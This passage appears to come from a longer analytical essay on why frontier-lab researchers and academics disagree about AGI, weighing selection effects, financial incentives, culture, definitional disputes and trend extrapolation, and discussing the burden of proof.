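Forecasts are a better test of whether insiders know more. In Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of predictions, AI experts underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The company heads may have had better information, or they may always be optimistic and have done well because progress was unusually fast.

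### Who takes the job, and who pays

Optimists may also be more likely to join the companies in the first place. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested this to AFP (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Frontier researchers also told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the laboratories.

Selection of this kind can produce a large divide even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new researchers think present methods will reach AGI and 700 do not. If 40% of the believers and 10% of the doubters take laboratory jobs, and the rest join universities, the laboratories get 120 believers and 70 doubters. Believers then make up 63% of laboratory researchers and 22% of university researchers. This gap would not be evidence of which group is right. To measure how much selection matters, somebody would have to ask researchers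 for their views before they choose a job and again a few years later. Wilmers and colleagues tracked employees' output in this way, but not their beliefs.

Money is another possible influence. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Some of Field and colleagues' more sceptical interviewees also said that laboratories depend on investors, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate. The headline of Nolan's (2026) article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* mentions both "true believers" and "IPO hopefuls", people hoping to gain from the company's sale of shares to the public. Both groups would probably give optimistic answers to a survey, so we can't tell from the 91% how many people belong to each.

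In Field and colleagues' anonymous interviews, frontier researchers mostly described a clear path to artificial general intelligence. If commercial interest affected only what people say in public, they should have sounded more doubtful. But money can also affect what people sincerely believe, and anonymity doesn't correct for that.

Some people act against their financial interest. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. That charge makes more sense if he thinks the technology is powerful than if he thinks it is hype. But we can't tell from one resignation what most employees would believe without their salaries and shares. The four former frontier researchers in Field and colleagues' sample had mixed views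 about the path. Their views are hard to interpret, because they may have left over doubts they already had.

### Industry is not the same as a frontier laboratory

Working for a profit-making company does not seem to be enough to make researchers optimistic, since the effect does not appear across the industry. In Field's separate survey, industry respondents were no more confident than academics that existing methods could produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7% compared with 4%).

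Most machine learning engineers and researchers in industry do not work at a frontier laboratory. An engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank works for an employer with a commercial interest in AI, but has no early access to the best models and no colleagues trying to build AGI. The three interviewees from other companies were also more cautious than the frontier researchers. These results are evidence against a general effect of working in industry, but they do not rule out a strong effect at the few companies whose value depends on AGI.

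Researchers at frontier companies don't all think alike either. Yann LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that scaling would not be enough, although he was Meta's chief AI scientist and the company was spending heavily on language models. He was also promoting a different approach, which gave him a reason to doubt the usual one.

### Criticism and embarrassment

Universities have their own biases. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Peer reviewers also reward people who find faults. But this scepticism is partly reasonable, because AI researchers have often promised more than they delivered.

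A habit of criticism doesn't explain why academics doubt AGI in particular. A critical reader could just as well attack the proof that learning is intractable, as Guerzhoy did. The professor who described this culture was also one of the optimists, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

A more specific explanation is that academics fear embarrassment. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier laboratory guessed, as an outsider, that academics avoided the subject because they might lose funding.

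Embarrassment probably stops academics from thinking the question through, rather than from admitting that they are privately optimistic. If they were hiding their optimism, anonymity should have removed much of the difference between them and the frontier researchers, but it did not. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever consider the question, whereas interviewees at the laboratories said that leaders encouraged such discussions. The taboo has since weakened, at least in public. The International Conference on Machine Learning included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026, and several prominent academics signed the paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues.

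Researchers at laboratories may face the opposite pressure. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Someone there who doubts the case for artificial general intelligence might feel as awkward as someone who accepts it would in a university department.

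Some of the apparent difference between universities and laboratories may be a difference between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies just wanted to make money from applications. European interviewees described similar scepticism. The 25 interviews are too few to separate the effect of location from that of employer.

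### Does certainty grow with distance?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, gave a reason to expect the opposite of what Field and colleagues found. He argued that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are quite uncertain about it, because they see its problems. People one step away, such as managers who are committed to the technology but don't test it themselves, are the most certain. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders and people committed to a rival technology. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the "certainty trough".

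In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, less than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in an earlier poll. O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey supports a related idea, that "distance lends enchantment", but these figures fit it poorly because the public, who are further from the technology, were less enchanted by it. The survey also measured how much opinions varied among researchers better than it measured how sure each researcher was.

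MacKenzie's idea could still apply inside the companies. If so, frontier researchers, who train the models, should be less certain than their colleagues in sales or finance. The 91% figure cannot test this, because it combines all departments and shows how many people expect a Nobel-level discovery, not how confident they are. A thousand people who each think it 60% likely would all count as expecting it. A fair test would compare the probabilities given by researchers and other staff at the same company.

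Frontier researchers' greater confidence in the path looks like evidence against MacKenzie's theory if academics are the people one step away from the research, but it fits the theory if academics are outsiders or supporters of rival methods. The theory makes a clear prediction only if someone decides in advance how close each group is.

### Judging between biased experts

A group can be biased and still be right, so an outsider should ask how likely each side's members would be to say the same thing if they were wrong, rather than dismiss what they believe.

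Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a clear path to automated AI research exists. She guesses that a frontier researcher would report a clear path 90% of the time if there were one, and 70% of the time even if there weren't, because of selection, money and company culture. Such a report should raise her estimate only to 56%. If the researcher reports major obstacles instead, her estimate should fall to 25%, because the biases push against that answer. For the same reason, the professor's statement that he saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work is more informative than the same statement from a frontier researcher. This method is easy to abuse, because anyone can find a few dissenters to quote in a large group.

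Agreement within a group is also weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who judge independently. If more than a thousand employees of one company work with the same tools and listen to the same talks, their judgements are not independent.

Evidence that doesn't depend on either group's testimony is better. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who writes about science, had heard from well-informed people who expected superintelligence within a few years and from others who thought language models were close to their limit. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a problem from his old field that he set AI companies, and that Claude solved a month later. He wanted a task that he knew was hard because he had tried something similar, and that required a lot of calculation rather than a new idea.

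Anthropic published von Hippel's account, and it would have had less reason to publish a failure. But he had chosen the problem himself and announced it beforehand, so the company could not pick an easy one. The result refutes the sceptics who had told him such models would never do impressive work in physics. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, or about whether AI can come up with new ideas, which he had deliberately left out of the test.

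Outsiders can run such tests only on models they can use. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected laboratories to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason was that a release would help competitors. Several interviewees wanted companies to have to report how far they have automated their own research. Such reports would give outsiders something to check even if they could not use the models.

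## Where critics and proponents talk past each other

Tests and reports can settle an argument only if both sides agree beforehand on what the results would mean. Goldfeder and colleagues think much of the disagreement over AGI "stems less from evidence than from terminology". The best example is the dispute over whether AGI already exists, since both sides accept mostly the same facts.

### Has AGI already arrived?

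In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook with Stuart Russell, argued that chatbots had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Earlier programs did one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing infections, but a chatbot could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages and try tasks its designers had never imagined. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower than its successors but already general-purpose.

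In their reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They said that a nine-year-old could multiply five-digit numbers better than a language model, and that having many uses doesn't make something intelligent. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and people now use them for much else, but nobody calls them AGI.

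The two pairs agreed on the models' main weaknesses, though they disagreed about some abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said in their first paragraph that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They thought that fixing every flaw would amount to building superintelligence, whereas Marcus and Davis thought AGI had to be reliable.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. They used a common definition of general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous). Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes their three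 tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; olympiad gold medals and PhD-level work in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that few people ever reach the third.

The table shows how they and readers of the blog interpreted the same facts.

| Fact | Chen and colleagues | Readers who objected |
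| --- | --- | --- |
| Models state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases too | A professor knows roughly where their own knowledge ends |
| Models act only when someone gives them a task | The Oracle of Delphi only answered questions | General intelligence includes forming new goals |
| Models need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | So large a gap suggests that children learn differently |
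| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Controlling a body is one of the things human minds do |

The last objection is a good one, because Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by comparison with people, then called it biased to expect models to have a human ability they lack. But no experiment would settle any of these disputes, because the two sides disagree about what to count.

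In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, and they treat economic definitions as a later weakening. But Gubrud's 1997 paper, which contains the earliest known use of the term, already described systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

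They also dismissed AI's early successes in mathematics, partly because some of the problems might have remained open for being obscure rather than difficult. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof need not change either side's verdict. Chen and colleagues had already decided that AGI was here, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues wanted flexibility and reliability outside tests. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* essay, sensibly objects more to the essay's question than to its argument. AGI has arrived if it means broad knowledge and expert answers, but not if it means METR's standard of expert work on projects that last months.

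### Performance and understanding

Chen and colleagues argue that when we judge other people's intelligence, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded on new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

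The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more radical objection on Daily Nous. In principle, a table listing an answer to every possible message could hold any typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10<sup>1,477</sup> possible messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table but considers this irrelevant. He is right that the example refutes a purely behavioural definition of intelligence. Behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence, because a real machine that answers unfamiliar questions well cannot be looking up every answer.

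The two sides would be discussing the same thing if they asked whether the way models produce answers makes them fail where people would cope. In an example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, models judging the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdicts as people, but were confident in cases where people held back for lack of evidence. Because this is a difference in behaviour, researchers can measure it and developers can try to remove it. Searle's question is whether a model that no longer made this mistake would really understand the news. The answer doesn't affect whether the model counts as AGI under most definitions, including the one by Legg and Hutter that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite.

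### Exams and jobs

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models trained to do well on tests do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from those tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded something similar in 2023, when they wrote that models could pass the exams for lawyers and doctors but were not fully qualified to be either. Passing an exam is better evidence of ability in a person, who can usually do many related things as well.

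*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover all of them. That is too strong, because a test can provide some evidence without covering everything. Passing a driving test that leaves out motorways, for example, is still some evidence that a person can drive.

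Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer economic evidence, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But that figure depends on how much work companies find it profitable to automate, so it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Both sides could say whether a model that started an ordinary job on the same day as a person would be doing it as well as the person six months later.

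### This method, any method, and when

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig complained about critics who think machine learning is "theoretically incapable of general intelligence". They gave Marcus as an example, although they noted that he thinks neural networks may be part of the solution. They also called it arbitrary to assume that only living things can be intelligent. Marcus and Davis did not need to defend either position. They replied that AGI was probably "at least a few paradigm shifts away", accepting that it is possible and arguing only that something is missing.

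Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separated these complaints into prescriptive and empirical ones. A prescriptive critic says a system doesn't count as AGI, whatever it can do, unless its builders used a certain method. An empirical critic predicts that a certain method won't work, and a system built that way can refute the prediction by passing a well-designed test. Marcus and Davis were mostly empirical critics, since they said language models were bad at planning and at keeping track of the world. The two sides could therefore agree on an unfamiliar task that requires both abilities and see whether a model can do it. The ARC-AGI-3 games came fairly close to such a test, and the best models now do well on them.

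The phrase "a few paradigm shifts" also leaves the timing open. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. Someone who thinks AGI needs two more ideas as big as the transformer could still expect it in the 2030s. The two sides can only find out whether they disagree about timing if each gives a year and a probability.

### What AI can do and what it changes

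Narayanan and Kapoor say that people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development", because AI has its effects when people deploy it. The AI Futures Project replied that the disagreement is "paradigmatic". Its forecasters expect self-improving AI to become so capable that any calculation of its limits will be irrelevant. They are answering a claim about how AI affects society with a claim about what AI will be able to do.

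*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two camps wrote together, describes their differences. The AI 2027 forecasters think the next decade could bring superintelligence, tiny factories that build with molecules, and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of satellites that collect a star's energy). Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth of the kind earlier technologies brought.

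A more specific question would help. Suppose that in 2028 a company has AI that does all its research without people. What could the company do in 2029 without the agreement of a customer, supplier or regulator? One person might answer that it could only write better software, and another that it could design robots that build factories. This is a real disagreement, which engineers and economists could help resolve.

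### Hype and ideology

Some critics care less about whether AGI is feasible than about who wants it and why. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), whose description calls the essay's claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Calling a claim hype means saying that it goes beyond the evidence, so somebody still has to examine the evidence. Bender's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning does address the technology, and AI companies' incentive to exaggerate does not affect the argument's strength.

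In a 2024 paper, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres ask why AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres blame a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they trace it to the eugenics movement. Globaia, in notes on the paper, adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

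Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the goal of building AGI came from, its history doesn't show whether anyone can reach it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, was a Russian cosmist who believed that humanity's destiny was to spread through space. A modern form of cosmism is one of the ideologies on Gebru and Torres's list. Tsiolkovsky's philosophy explains why he cared about rockets, but engineers had to find out separately whether rockets could reach orbit.

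Their argument is much more relevant to whether anyone should build AGI. If a few people with unusual beliefs chose the goal, everyone else has good reason to ask whether it deserves so much money and who will benefit. Those questions become more urgent if AGI is feasible. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree that society needs to discuss who benefits and who is harmed, but object to confusing what AGI is with what it should be. A critic can claim that AGI is both a bad goal and unreachable, but needs a separate argument for each.

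Motives also affect how far we should trust someone's testimony. Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. This is a fair reason to discount an employee's forecast, but not to discount a proof that a computer has checked. In another article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry may have spread the story, but Turing and Good worried about losing control of intelligent machines before there was an AI industry.

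Proponents speculate about motives too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest that people resist the idea of AGI because they want humans to be special or because they fear for the economy. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer their arguments.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Researchers can also be wrong about what the other side thinks. In a 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues asked language specialists whether they agreed with each statement and to guess how many of their peers would agree.

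| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in language processing | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

About one in six researchers believed that scaling is enough, but anyone who wrote a paper against that belief probably imagined that about half the field held it. The survey statement expressing the belief was strong, since it covered every important problem and allowed for all the computing power and data that might exist this century. A much larger share, 57%, agreed with the milder statement that recent large-scale work had taken significant steps towards AGI. Roughly 40% or more must therefore have thought that scaling was progress but would not be enough.

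Some respondents also drew distinctions that people miss in debates. Since 51% thought a text-only model could understand language and only 36% thought text-only tests could measure this, at least about 15% must have thought that a model might understand language even if such tests couldn't show it. And 23% thought AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but did not think AGI should be a priority for their field.

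Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined, and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt. Two people who gave the same answer may therefore have meant different things. The 327 respondents, 58% of whom lived in the United States, were about 5% of those eligible. The percentages are also too old to be a good guide to current opinion.

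### Trends and thought experiments

If critics and proponents agreed on definitions, they would stop arguing over whether AGI has arrived. They would also see that a critic of language models may not disagree with someone who expects AGI eventually. But they would still have to judge how far to trust trends in AI progress.

Jacob Steinhardt, whose posts on AI risk were the best received by the researchers Gates and Burns surveyed, describes two styles of thinking in *More Is Different for AI*. The Engineering style, which he says most machine learning researchers favour, predicts the future by extending trends in data. The Philosophy style relies more on thought experiments about systems that don't exist yet. He thinks committed engineers find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most engineering work does little for long-term safety. He estimates that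 the median machine learning researcher has about 0% sympathy for Philosophy. This is his impression from working in the field, and he was writing about safety, but it is consistent with the complaints about philosophy that Gates and Burns received.

Steinhardt told a reader that most researchers would base a prediction on 95% data and 5% philosophy, and that he would recommend something closer to half and half because trends in AI often break. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (January 2022), he describes small networks that learned every training example of a mathematical task within 1,000 steps but got almost every new example wrong. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to improve on new examples, and by a million they were nearly perfect. Anyone who had extended the early trend would have expected them to go on failing.

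Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite research suggesting that some sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score models. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The jump matters to a user who needs the whole answer, but a researcher who tracked single digits would see steady progress. Some jumps are therefore predictable with a better measure, though it is often hard to know in advance which measure to use.

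Extrapolating from trends can support either side. In 2022 it gave researchers a reason to dismiss strange scenarios about superintelligence. By late 2026 the length of tasks that AI could complete was growing so fast that a researcher who extrapolated in the same way might find those scenarios plausible.

### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Dan Williams discusses the burden of proof in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will automate most AI research and speed it up within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams favours what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and doesn't assume that the human mind works in some way no machine could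 copy, but doubts the speed and scale of what the "crazy AI people" predict. Williams thinks even the strongest sceptical arguments don't show that the "crazy AI people" are wrong about the direction.

One of his reasons for doubt is about priors, or what people should expect before looking at the particular evidence. He writes that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But it is hard to decide which claim is extraordinary. Suppose a model can finish tasks that take a person one working day. If that length doubles every four months, in two years models will manage tasks of 64 working days, or about three months of work. If the doubling time returns to seven months, roughly the average since 2019, they will manage about 11 days. A proponent can say that a sudden slowdown needs explaining, a sceptic can say that six more doublings in a row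 would be remarkable, and no definition of AGI will settle that disagreement.

Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. One such miss proves little, because about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3% should happen. But Todd's review found that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a better reason to think that their default scepticism about what AI can do was too strong. It gives less reason to abandon scepticism about how fast society will change.

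The burden of proof also depends on the decision. An investor should demand strong evidence that superintelligence is close before putting all her savings into AI companies. A government needs much less evidence to justify an emergency plan, since a plan costs little and could be useful even if the danger is unlikely. Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. He concludes that responsible sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.
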